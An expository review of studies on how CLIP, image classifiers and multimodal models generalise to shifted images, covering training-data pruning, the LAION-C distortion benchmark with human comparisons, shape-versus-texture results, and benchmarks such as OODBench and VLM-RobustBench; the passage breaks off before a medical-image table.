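Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how similar web images are to the test images. They used a CLIP encoder to turn each image into a vector, and measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. LAION-400M contained a near-duplicate, such as the same drawing slightly cropped, for 3.1 per cent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained one for only 0.04 per cent.

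A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised sketches more accurately when its training data contained similar images. It recognised 35 per cent of the sketches whose nearest neighbour in the training data was quite different (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69 per cent of those with a duplicate. On its own, this correlation is weak evidence that the similar images helped, because a plain drawing of a common object is easy to recognise and probably also has more similar images online.

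Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore pruned LAION until it was no more similar to each test set than ImageNet is. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image with a higher similarity to that test image. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image above 0.6 is deleted. This probably removes most other sketches of violins but keeps a sketch of a trumpet with a similarity of 0.5.

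They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its many redundant images, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. They then trained a small CLIP model from scratch on each pruned version.

| Pruned against | LAION images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
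| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Even when its training data was pruned against all six test sets, the model lost only 6 points on sketches and 5 on ImageNet-R. Effective robustness also remained after pruning. The model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on data pruned against ImageNet-Sketch scored 44.8 per cent on that test, while the trend among ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14 per cent for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. They concluded that training images closely resembling the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's success, and that CLIP learned features that generalise from the scale and diversity of its data.

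For ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the method removed only a small number of images, fewer than 300,000 for each, because LAION is not noticeably closer to these test sets than ImageNet is. Accuracy on the corresponding test set changed by less than half a point.

### Removing a whole style

Deleting the sketches that resemble a test image leaves all the others in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues knew this and did not claim to have removed a whole domain. Removing one would have required a classifier that recognises sketches almost perfectly, and a decision about how to classify tattoos and small drawings on photographed objects. The following year, several of the same researchers built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

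The researchers labelled 19,000 images from LAION and 12,000 from the standard test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous, according to their texture. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, even if computer-generated, while those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. The researchers trained classifiers on part of these labels and set the thresholds so high that, on a validation sample, 98 per cent of the images assigned to a category belonged there. These strict thresholds left most of LAION-200M unassigned, but yielded 57 million natural images, which they called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions.

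Renditions made up at least 7.9 per cent of LAION-200M by this strict count and about 14 per cent by a looser one, compared with 0.4 and 1.2 per cent of ImageNet's training set. In several of the tests, including ImageNet-R, at least 5 per cent of the images belonged to the other category, so the researchers also made cleaned versions of the tests.

They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

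| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The mixture in the second row makes a cleaner comparison than the random sample, which also contains many ambiguous images. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy by less than a point on the natural tests and raised it by 23 points on the others.

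Adding more natural images did not make up for the missing renditions. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images, and at every size the model trained on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of its counterpart on most of the rendition tests. Even this ratio may be too high, because a few renditions may have slipped into the natural training sets. On a second held-out sample from LAION, 95 per cent of the images that the classifier called natural were natural.

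### How both results can be true

The two experiments removed different kinds of images. When the researchers ran their new classifier on the 2023 training set that had been pruned against all six tests, they still found about 11 million renditions by the strict count, compared with 16 million in LAION-200M. The pruning had removed the drawings most like the test images but left many others in the same style.

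That many renditions is probably enough. In the 2024 experiments, training on 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on the rendition tests, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The 2023 model trained on more than 180 million images in total. It could learn from photographs what a violin looks like, learn from sketches of trumpets how drawings depict things, and combine the two to recognize a sketch of a violin.

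Combining a known object with a known style is a real form of generalisation, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues had listed it as an open question. But it is easier than classifying ImageNet-Sketch images after seeing almost no drawings. The 44.8 per cent accuracy and the predicted 14 per cent therefore come from models facing different problems. The 2023 measurements remain valid, but for drawings the later experiment undermines the explanation based on general scale and diversity.

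Drawings and close lookalikes in the training data do not explain CLIP's lead on unusual photographs. Models trained only on LAION's natural images had about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet as models trained on the full mixture. Other features of web photographs might explain the lead, such as a wider range of camera angles and untidy rooms, but neither experiment removed photographs of that kind as a category.

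These are all small contrastive models. The researchers expect the result to hold for larger training sets because the ratio was so stable, and for other architectures because earlier work found that the data mattered more. A large multimodal model with a CLIP encoder probably inherits the same dependence on style, but nobody has trained one on style-cleaned data to check.

### Six distortions that are rare on the web

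Noise and blur would be harder to filter out of a web collection than drawings, because they range from barely visible to severe. LAION-C, which Li and colleagues released in 2025, uses new distortions that are rare on the web instead of relying on such filtering. Its images are further from LAION than those of ImageNet-C, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance.

Three of its six distortions are the mosaic of small photographs, the bent vertical lines and the chessboard of light and dark squares. A fourth, "glitched", shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels. The last two cover the picture, one with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars, and the other with 100 to 1,200 "stickers", small patches from other photographs. At the strongest of the five levels, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90 per cent of the object.

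Li and colleagues grouped photographs from 285 classes in ImageNet's validation set into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and tool. They applied six distortions at five strengths to 273 photographs per broad class, producing 131,040 test images. They ran 58 vision models on the test, most of which had used ImageNet's labels in their final stage of training. They also gave 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro a sample of 48,000 images. The prompt described the 16 classes and required a one-word answer, so random guessing would score 6.25 per cent.

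Nineteen students did the same task in a darkened room, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They had practised on images with other distortions, and they earned a bonus for high accuracy.

To check whether low scores on such images only meant that the distortion had destroyed the object, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion LAION images, on 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 99.8 per cent on undistorted photographs and averaged 57 per cent on distorted ones, a robustness gap of about 42 points. Fine-tuning raised its average on distorted photographs to 88 per cent, so most of the gap was avoidable.

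The effect of fine-tuning varies by distortion. On vertical lines at the greatest strength, accuracy rose from 19 to 90 per cent, so the images contained information that the model had failed to use before fine-tuning. On the strongest mosaics, accuracy reached only 48 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model relied on cues that no person would use. The fine-tuning check therefore shows how much signal remains in the images, and a model without fine-tuning cannot be expected to do as well.

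### The scores of models and people

| Distortion | EVA giant | EVA-02 large | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Chessboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
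| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average of all six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on distorted images, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. The overall averages support this, with EVA giant, a vision transformer, beating the best people by 12 points and the ResNet-50, typical of the older classifiers, trailing the average person by 27.

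However, much of the lead comes from three distortions (chessboard, shapes and stickers), on which the best model was 18 to 41 points ahead of the best person. The best person was still slightly ahead on mosaics and glitched images. On vertical lines, the best model led by 3 points, although people beat every model when the distortion was strongest.

The same split is sharper in the two large multimodal models. Both beat the best person on the chessboard, shapes and stickers, though GPT-4o's lead on stickers was under a point. Both did worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched images, and Gemini also did worse on vertical lines. GPT-4o scored 54 and the best person 55, but these close scores don't show how much their results differed by type of image.

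The human figures also have limits. Each participant apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" is a composite of several people. Participants had 2.5 seconds per image, and more time might have helped them find an object behind a thousand shapes. Most of the vision models had trained on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, from the same source as the test images.

Li and colleagues suggest that models do well on the covered images partly because they use the background. If stickers hide almost all of a boat, some water may still be visible. Relying on the spurious correlation between boats and water raises accuracy on these images but would fail on a boat in a car park.

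### Did web training help with the new distortions?

The results give a rough answer to this, though Li and colleagues do not state it. If web-scale training made models more robust to distortions in general, a model with web pretraining should do better on LAION-C than one without it that has the same ImageNet accuracy. In some pairs it did worse. A ConvNeXt model pretrained on two billion LAION images scored 87.6 per cent on ImageNet and 42.3 on LAION-C, while BEiT-v2 large, pretrained on ImageNet alone, scored 87.4 and 47.7. The LAION-C gap was wider between two smaller transformers. The one pretrained on LAION scored 85.4 on ImageNet and 36.4 on LAION-C, and the one trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 85.5 and 47.1.

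The models in these pairs also differ in size and design, so the comparisons are not controlled. The smaller LAION model, for example, divides its images into much coarser patches. All the models were also fine-tuned on ImageNet, which can remove robustness gained in pretraining. Larger models with CLIP pretraining reached about 57 per cent on LAION-C, with ImageNet accuracy only a point above BEiT's. Still, these comparisons show no gap close to the 35 points by which CLIP beat an equally accurate classifier on ImageNet-Sketch.

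The two best models also did not have the most data. The EVA models were pretrained on 30 and 38 million images by predicting hidden parts of each picture, which may help them recognize images that are mostly covered. But a CLIP-type model supplied the training targets, so web data influenced the EVA models at least indirectly.

ImageNet-C still has some use for comparing web-trained models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60 per cent on it, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about five in six pairs of models came in the same order on both. But ImageNet-C is no longer a good measure of how far a good model's accuracy drops when a distortion is new to it.

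### Whether models and people fail on the same images

Two observers with equal accuracy may get quite different images right. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers agree with how often they would agree by chance. They count as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

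e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

With p as the agreement actually observed,

error consistency = (p − e) / (1 − e)

If a model and a person both score 55 per cent, they would agree on 50.5 per cent of the images by chance. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, their error consistency is 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39. If they agree on only 50.5 per cent, it is zero, despite their equal accuracy.

The models' error consistency with people ranged from about 0 to 0.45, much the same as earlier work had found for older models. Their accuracy had caught up with people's, but their pattern of errors had not become noticeably more human. This matters for predicting a model's failures, because a high score gives little assurance that the model will succeed on the images that people find easy.

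It is harder to say how much the models differ from people. Two people would not fail on exactly the same images either, so the right comparison is how consistent people are with one another, not a perfect score of 1. Li and colleagues could not measure that consistency because each distorted image went to only one participant. The measure also ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so a person who mistakes a distorted fish for a snake and a model that mistakes it for a chair count as agreeing.

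### When only the shape is left

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. In nine experiments comparing people with the convolutional networks of the time, the networks leaned towards texture and people towards shape.

In September 2026 the journal *iScience* published a much broader comparison, led by Biyu He of New York University with Mugihiko Kato as first author. According to an account in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 neural networks. They turned some pictures into solid black silhouettes and reduced others to a texture, such as fur, with no outline. Other pictures were filled with many small copies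 of objects, which preserved the details but destroyed the overall shape. The networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes, and no network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions.

Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents this as a structural problem that more data or larger models will not solve, but comparing already trained networks cannot establish that. Voss also reports the team's leading hypothesis, that the problem comes from training on large image collections in which texture reliably predicts the label, which would be a problem with the data.

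Neither account gives accuracy figures, but *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* does. It too set shape against texture, using objects rendered from 3D models. When the outline was the only shape cue, people identified the shape in 87 per cent of trials, while five top-performing networks did so in 35 per cent on average. The experimenters told people whether to judge by shape or by texture, but scored the networks on the probabilities they gave to each. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the networks named either the shape or the texture correctly in only 61 per cent of trials.

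These networks chose the shape more often than the texture (35 per cent against 27), so their main problem was poor shape recognition, not a preference for texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measures shape recognition directly. It uses pairs of images made from the same local pieces in different arrangements, so that one might depict a rabbit and the other a teapot. A model gets credit only for recognising both. Among 86 models, those with higher scores tended to be more robust to noise.

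The apparent contradiction between the *iScience* and LAION-C results may come from differences in the information their images retain. A silhouette has no colour, texture, inner detail or background. A photograph covered by stickers or a chessboard pattern keeps some of all four, and the best models had their largest leads on these images. Mosaics and vertical lines preserve the overall arrangement and colours but destroy local detail, and the best people and the best models were nearly level on them. People's relative advantage thus seems to grow as the task depends more on overall form. This is only a plausible reading, because it compares separate experiments, one with 16 possible answers and the other with 48 categories.

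Unfamiliarity is probably not the main reason the networks performed poorly on silhouettes. Black silhouettes are common online, in road signs, icons and clip art, so any networks in the study that were trained on web images had probably been trained on many silhouettes.

It is uncertain whether the shape result applies to large multimodal models, because neither account of the *iScience* study mentions any among the networks. The errors that Li and colleagues collected from GPT-4o suggest it might. When GPT-4o made mistakes on the sticker images, it typically named something shown on the stickers instead of the object behind them. Given a mosaic of a piece of fruit, it answered "butterfly" and explained that many of the small pictures showed butterflies.

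## How well do instruction-tuned models recognise everyday objects in shifted images?

Most of the models in the experiments so far were image classifiers or contrastive models. Three teams have run broad tests on instruction-tuned models that answer in free text. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini and eight open models, the newest being Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested newer open models, such as Qwen3-VL, but no proprietary ones. None of the three tested the leading proprietary models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

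### Drawings, camera traps and satellite images

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models zero-shot on 20 datasets. Nine datasets contain medical or molecular images, on which most models did little better than chance. The other 11 contain everyday objects, wild animals, satellite views, altered handwritten digits and computer-generated car interiors. The prompt listed the possible classes, and the model had to name the right one. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues collected the best published result of a specialised method on each dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

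| Dataset | Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4 | LLaVA | CLIP | Chance | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 99.3 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 14.3 | 99.0 |
| NICO++ | 93.4 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 88.5 |
| OfficeHome | 92.3 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 1.5 | 90.6 |
| DomainNet | 81.0 | 78.4 | 48.0 | 76.7 | 0.3 | 65.5 |
| VLCS | 84.9 | 53.1 | 97.5 | 73.4 | 20.0 | 85.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 69.0 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 69.6 |
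| iWildCam | 74.8 | 51.7 | 5.4 | 29.6 | 9.1 | 34.3 |
| FMoW | 31.2 | 23.2 | 14.8 | 21.1 | 11.6 | 38.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 81.6 | 70.9 | 64.4 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 75.7 |

The models scored highest on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Eleven of the 15 models scored above 94 per cent, and BLIP-2, a model from early 2023, scored 100, so there is little room left to measure improvement on PACS. Gemini also beat the earlier methods on NICO++, which shows objects in varied surroundings, and on OfficeHome and DomainNet, which mix photographs with drawings and other renditions.

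On these four datasets, however, CLIP was almost as accurate as GPT-4, which led by only 0.3 points on PACS and 1.7 on DomainNet. CLIP, a contrastive model, could already recognise most familiar objects in another medium, probably because its training data included drawings. GPT-4's lead was much larger on camera-trap photographs, at 46 points on TerraIncognita and 22 on iWildCam. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4 to explain the difference.

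Gemini scored 74.8 per cent on iWildCam's camera-trap photographs, more than twice the earlier best of 34.3. On FMoW's satellite images it scored 31.2 per cent, below the earlier best of 38.0, and the highest score among the 15 models was Qwen2-VL's 34.0. One plausible reason for the contrast is that the web has many good photographs of the animals that camera traps capture poorly. For satellite images, a model has to work out how people use buildings and land seen from directly above, and web photographs give it little practice at that.

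Gemini's lead on iWildCam is probably smaller than it looks. Researchers usually rank methods on this dataset by a measure that gives rare and common species equal weight, which tends to be well below plain accuracy. If the earlier 34.3 is such a score, it is not comparable with Gemini's 74.8. The chance level of 9.1 per cent is also odd, because Zhang and colleagues describe iWildCam as having 206 categories, which would put random guessing at 0.5 per cent.

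Some of the low scores probably have little to do with vision. Seven of the 15 models scored exactly zero on iWildCam, which again suggests that their replies matched no listed name. GPT-4 scored only 53.1 per cent on VLCS, a set of ordinary photographs in five common categories, while LLaVA scored 97.5 per cent. GPT-4 can surely tell these categories apart, since it gets 78 per cent right among DomainNet's 345 classes. Its low score is more likely due to photographs that show, for example, a person, a chair and a dog at once, when only one of them counts as correct.

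These results support the claim that the better models of 2024 were accurate on many shifted images of everyday objects. They provide no evidence about the other two claims. Zhang and colleagues did not pair each dataset with a reference test, so their scores can't be used to calculate a robustness gap or effective robustness.

### Objects that captions leave out

For OODBench, Lin and colleagues compared a reference set of images with a shifted one. Unusually, they built the shifted set by searching four existing datasets for objects that models were likely to overlook, rather than by collecting new kinds of image. COCO and LVIS contain everyday photographs, and nuScenes and Cityscapes contain street scenes taken from cars. All four include labels for the objects in each picture.

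CLIP and BLIP-2 scored each labelled object against its image. The argument for using such scores rests on how these models learn. Let p(c) be how often a description c occurs among the training captions, and p(c | x) how often it accompanies the image x. Lin and colleagues show that a perfectly trained contrastive model would give the pair the score

f(x, c) = τ log( p(c | x) / p(c) ) + b(x)

Here τ is a constant and b(x) is the same for every description of the image. A low score means that the image barely raises the probability of the description. For example, almost no caption for a photograph of a family at dinner mentions the salt cellar, so "salt cellar" scores low even though one is on the table.

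Lin and colleagues flagged an object if its score fell below 0.05. The hard split contains objects that both scoring models flagged, and the simple split contains objects that only one flagged. The human check was meant to keep only objects that were unrelated to the main subject of the picture or had an abnormal form, such as a skateboard made of cake. The reference set consists of random pairs of images and categories, excluding any the scoring models had flagged.

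Each image-object pair produced two questions, one asking whether the image contains the object and one asking whether it does not. The final benchmark has about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard questions. A model can score below the 50 per cent chance level because, if it overlooks an object and answers consistently, it gets both questions wrong.

| Model | Reference | Simple | Hard | Gap, reference to hard |
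|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 22 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 24 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 27 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 22 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 33 |

All ten models lost 22 to 33 points on the hard split. GPT-4o and Gemini were no better than the best small open model. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL had the smallest gaps, about 22 points each, although Qwen2.5-VL was over five points more accurate than LLaVA-NeXT on both sets. Qwen2.5-VL also did worse on the simple split than on the hard one, so the "simple" and "hard" labels do not match the difficulty of the objects for every model.

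The averages combine very different results from four datasets. GPT-4o scored 81.3 per cent on the hard objects from Cityscapes, 70.5 on those from COCO, 58.9 on those from nuScenes (where its reference accuracy was 86.7) and 41.7 on those from LVIS. All ten models scored below 50 per cent on LVIS, worse than random guessing, which means they usually answered that these objects were absent. LVIS has a much larger vocabulary than COCO, and either the models could not find the objects or they used different names for them than the annotators did.

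In most of the errors, the model missed an object that was in the image. Recall, the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that the model got right, fell from 95.7 to 71.0 per cent for GPT-4o, from 93.5 to 57.1 for Qwen2-VL and from 84.3 to 41.5 for LLaVA-NeXT. Lin and colleagues stress that this is dangerous in driving, where overlooking a pedestrian is worse than imagining one.

They also asked harder questions about images with at least two labelled categories. The model had to say whether an object was present, count how many there were, and compare the numbers of two kinds of object. On the reference set, GPT-4o was right about presence 94.8 per cent of the time and about the count 48.3 per cent of the time. On the hard split, these figures fell to 76.4 and 36.0 per cent. GPT-4o therefore counted poorly even when it could easily detect the objects, and it counted somewhat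 worse on the hard split.

### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Lin and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no test with a prompt that told the model to work through the information step by step. On the hard split, accuracy rose from 63.5 to 73.5 per cent for Gemini, from 59.1 to 69.3 for InternVL2 and from 58.5 to 67.1 for InternVL2.5. It barely changed for the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, and fell by 5 points for Llama.

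Gemini's gain came from questions with the correct answer "no". Its accuracy on these must have risen from about 61 to 82 per cent to produce the higher total, since its recall stayed at about 65 per cent. The hard objects are all in their pictures, so "no" is correct only when the question asks whether the image does *not* contain the object. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped Gemini handle the negative wording rather than find more objects. Recall did not improve in the two InternVL models either, apart from a change of 0.3 points in one of them.

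For GPT-4o, the same prompt lowered accuracy from 92.0 to 78.1 per cent on the reference set and from 65.1 to 63.6 per cent on the hard split. Its robustness gap shrank from 27 points to about 15, even though accuracy fell on both sets. The size of the fall on the reference set is doubtful, because Lin and colleagues scored replies by searching them for "yes" or "no", and a long chain of reasoning can easily contain both words.

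### Are the hard objects out of distribution, or only hard to see?

Like ImageNet-A, the hard split consists of cases on which other models had already done badly. Several of the tested models contain an encoder trained much like the scoring models, so they probably do badly on the same cases. The reference set, by contrast, excludes every pair with a low score. Part of the gap between the two sets therefore comes from how the pairs were selected.

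When Lin and colleagues replaced the scoring models CLIP and BLIP-2 with GroupViT and LiT, the accuracy of four tested models on the flagged COCO objects changed little, by at most 2.2 points. But all these scorers learned by matching images with text, so they may share the same weaknesses. Lin and colleagues also varied the number of scorers from one to four. Accuracy was generally lowest with two, and they kept two partly because they judged the resulting set closest to the data that is truly out of distribution for the models. This reasoning is circular because it treats low accuracy as evidence of unfamiliarity.

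For their main reply, Lin and colleagues examined the training data of 50 open models that had trained on COCO and whose developers had published full lists of their data. They applied the same selection to COCO's training photographs, then searched all the text paired with each photograph in a model's training set, including captions, conversations and location labels, for the name of the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, the text mentioned less than 5 per cent of the flagged objects, and for 27 it mentioned less than 2 per cent (both figures allow for sampling error). They infer with 95 per cent confidence that at least 89 per cent of comparable open models would also fall below 5 per cent.

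The audit is good evidence that training texts seldom mention such objects, but much weaker evidence that the models had not learned to recognise them. A model may have been trained on one photograph whose text omits a fork and on thousands of others whose text mentions one, and some of those forks will have been just as small. The audit also covers the families of only two of the ten models in the main test, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5.

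The next step of the reply strengthens the objection. To extend the result from training photographs to test photographs, Lin and colleagues compared the flagged objects in the two sets using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions, here of image vectors and labels. Its square was at most 0.00042, less than the 0.00045 that they allowed for chance differences between random halves of the training set. The flagged test objects thus follow the same distribution as the flagged training objects, which makes them *in* distribution, in the ordinary sense, for a model trained on COCO.

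GPT-4o and Gemini cannot be audited this way, so Lin and colleagues compared the size of the two models' losses with those of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5. The losses were real, since none of 2,000 random reshufflings of the reference and hard questions produced a loss as large. They were also similar to the open models' losses, within a margin of 7 points for accuracy. But all four models would also show similar losses if the objects were hard for everyone to see.

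Lin and colleagues then tested the objection more directly. They used the object detector YOLOv8 to collect conventional hard examples from COCO, meaning objects it could not classify with confidence. Nine models answered questions about these and about OODBench's hard objects.

| Model | Loss on the detector's hard examples | Loss on OODBench's hard objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6.0 | 25.1 |
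| InternVL2-8B | 7.7 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.9 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 30.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.7 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 33.2 | 15.5 |

The average loss was about 19 points on both sets, but losses on the detector's examples varied much more from model to model. Models that did badly on one set tended to do relatively well on the other, although with nine models the correlation (−0.65) fell just short of statistical significance. When Lin and colleagues drew 1,000 fresh samples of detector-hard examples, the losses on each sample correlated above 0.9 with those on the original examples. The two sets also had few objects in common, as only 206 of OODBench's 5,079 hard COCO pairs (4.1 per cent) were also hard for the detector.

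They conclude that their objects are not merely hard, but the comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that these objects are not hard for the same reasons that objects are hard for YOLOv8. A detector searches the whole picture, and its confidence drops when an object is blurred or resembles something else. A model trained on captions may overlook a sharp object because captions describe the main subject. That is a real weakness, and the similar losses across models fit it well, but it can also occur in an ordinary photograph. The cake skateboard is a better example of a shifted image, and the overall scores do not separate such cases from the forks and salt cellars.

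A more direct test would compare flagged and unflagged objects of the same size, position and visibility. Until someone runs that test, OODBench is best read as evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 often missed marginal objects, and as only weak evidence about distribution shift.

### The same questions with damaged pictures

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by altering the images themselves and asking the same questions before and after. Saxena and colleagues did this with 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of perceiving and reasoning about pictures, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten options each. They applied 49 kinds of alteration. Forty-two come in three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in only one, making 133 altered versions of each test.

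Their main comparison covers nine models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model also answered the questions without any image, which allowed Saxena and colleagues to express a loss as a share of what the image had contributed:

visual gain = accuracy with the original image − accuracy with no image

relative corruption error = (accuracy with the original image − accuracy with the altered image) / visual gain

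An error of 100 per cent means the model does no better with the altered picture than with no picture. The table shows results on MMBench for five of the models. A model's average loss over the 133 versions is its mean relative corruption error multiplied by its visual gain.

| Model | Original images | Average loss | Largest loss | Largest loss at low strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 29.4 | 6.1 |
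| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 2.5 | 30.2 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 3.3 | 31.7 | 9.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 2.8 | 32.1 | 10.7 |

The average robustness gap is small, between 1.7 and 3.5 points across the nine models. At low strength, between 64 and 91 per cent of alterations lower a model's score by a point or less. But a few are very damaging. The worst one lowered Molmo2-8B's score by 33.9 points, or 70 per cent of what the pictures had contributed to it. Someone who tests a model on a handful of common corruptions could easily miss the damaging ones.

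How bad a distorted picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how much the models' scores fall. Severe darkening lowered the nine models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while the weakest setting of glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses came from an upsampling operation, which resamples the image, and from elastic distortion, which warps it. Saxena and colleagues call the models "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Results on LAION-C give some support to this description. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 compared well with people when shapes covered the picture, but less well when parts of it had moved.

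Familiarity may also explain some of the pattern, since warped photographs are probably much rarer on the web than dark or noisy ones. Saxena and colleagues did not compare their alterations with any training set, so their results cannot show whether the models handle spatial changes poorly in general or saw too few examples of these particular ones in training.

Two of the on-or-off alterations can change the correct answer to a question. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores more than 39 of the 42 other alterations did at full strength, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1 points. Saxena and colleagues infer that the models have strong expectations about which way up a picture should be. But if the question asks which of two cups is higher, or what colour a car is, a model that reads the altered picture perfectly will be marked wrong under the original answer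 key. Some of the loss may therefore come from outdated answers rather than poor recognition.

Some model families may resist corruption better than their ordinary accuracy predicts, but the evidence is too weak to establish a difference in effective robustness. InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.7 points higher than Qwen3-VL-4B on the original MMBench images, but about 0.7 points lower on average over the altered ones. With 869 questions, 0.7 points is six answers, and the nine models are too alike in accuracy to fit a reliable baseline.

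Losses on MMMU-Pro were much smaller, at most 14.5 points, but this doesn't show greater robustness, because the models gained little from the images to begin with. They scored between 31 and 42 per cent with the original images and lost only 7 to 17 points when the images were removed. Qwen3-VL-4B scored about half a point higher, on average, with the altered images than with the originals. The worst alteration lowered its score by 7.4 points, slightly more than the 7.1 it lost with no image.

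## How well do the models read medical, molecular and scientific images?

Most of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested on specialised images, such as tissue slides, CT scans and diagrams of molecules, did little better than chance. This may be because the web has far fewer of these images than photographs and drawings of everyday objects.

### Nine specialised tests

Five of the tests are medical. In Camelyon17, the model labels slides of lymph node tissue as normal or tumour. In HAM10000, it chooses among seven diagnoses for close-ups of skin lesions. Two tests use chest X-rays: in NIH-Chest the model picks the finding from a list of about 20, and in XCOVFour it decides whether the X-ray is healthy or shows COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. In CT-XCOV, it decides whether a CT scan shows COVID-19. The other four tests come from DrugOOD, a collection of drug-discovery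 data, and the model decides whether the molecule in a drawing is biologically active.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for four models, all from 2024 or earlier, beside the best published result of a specialised method.

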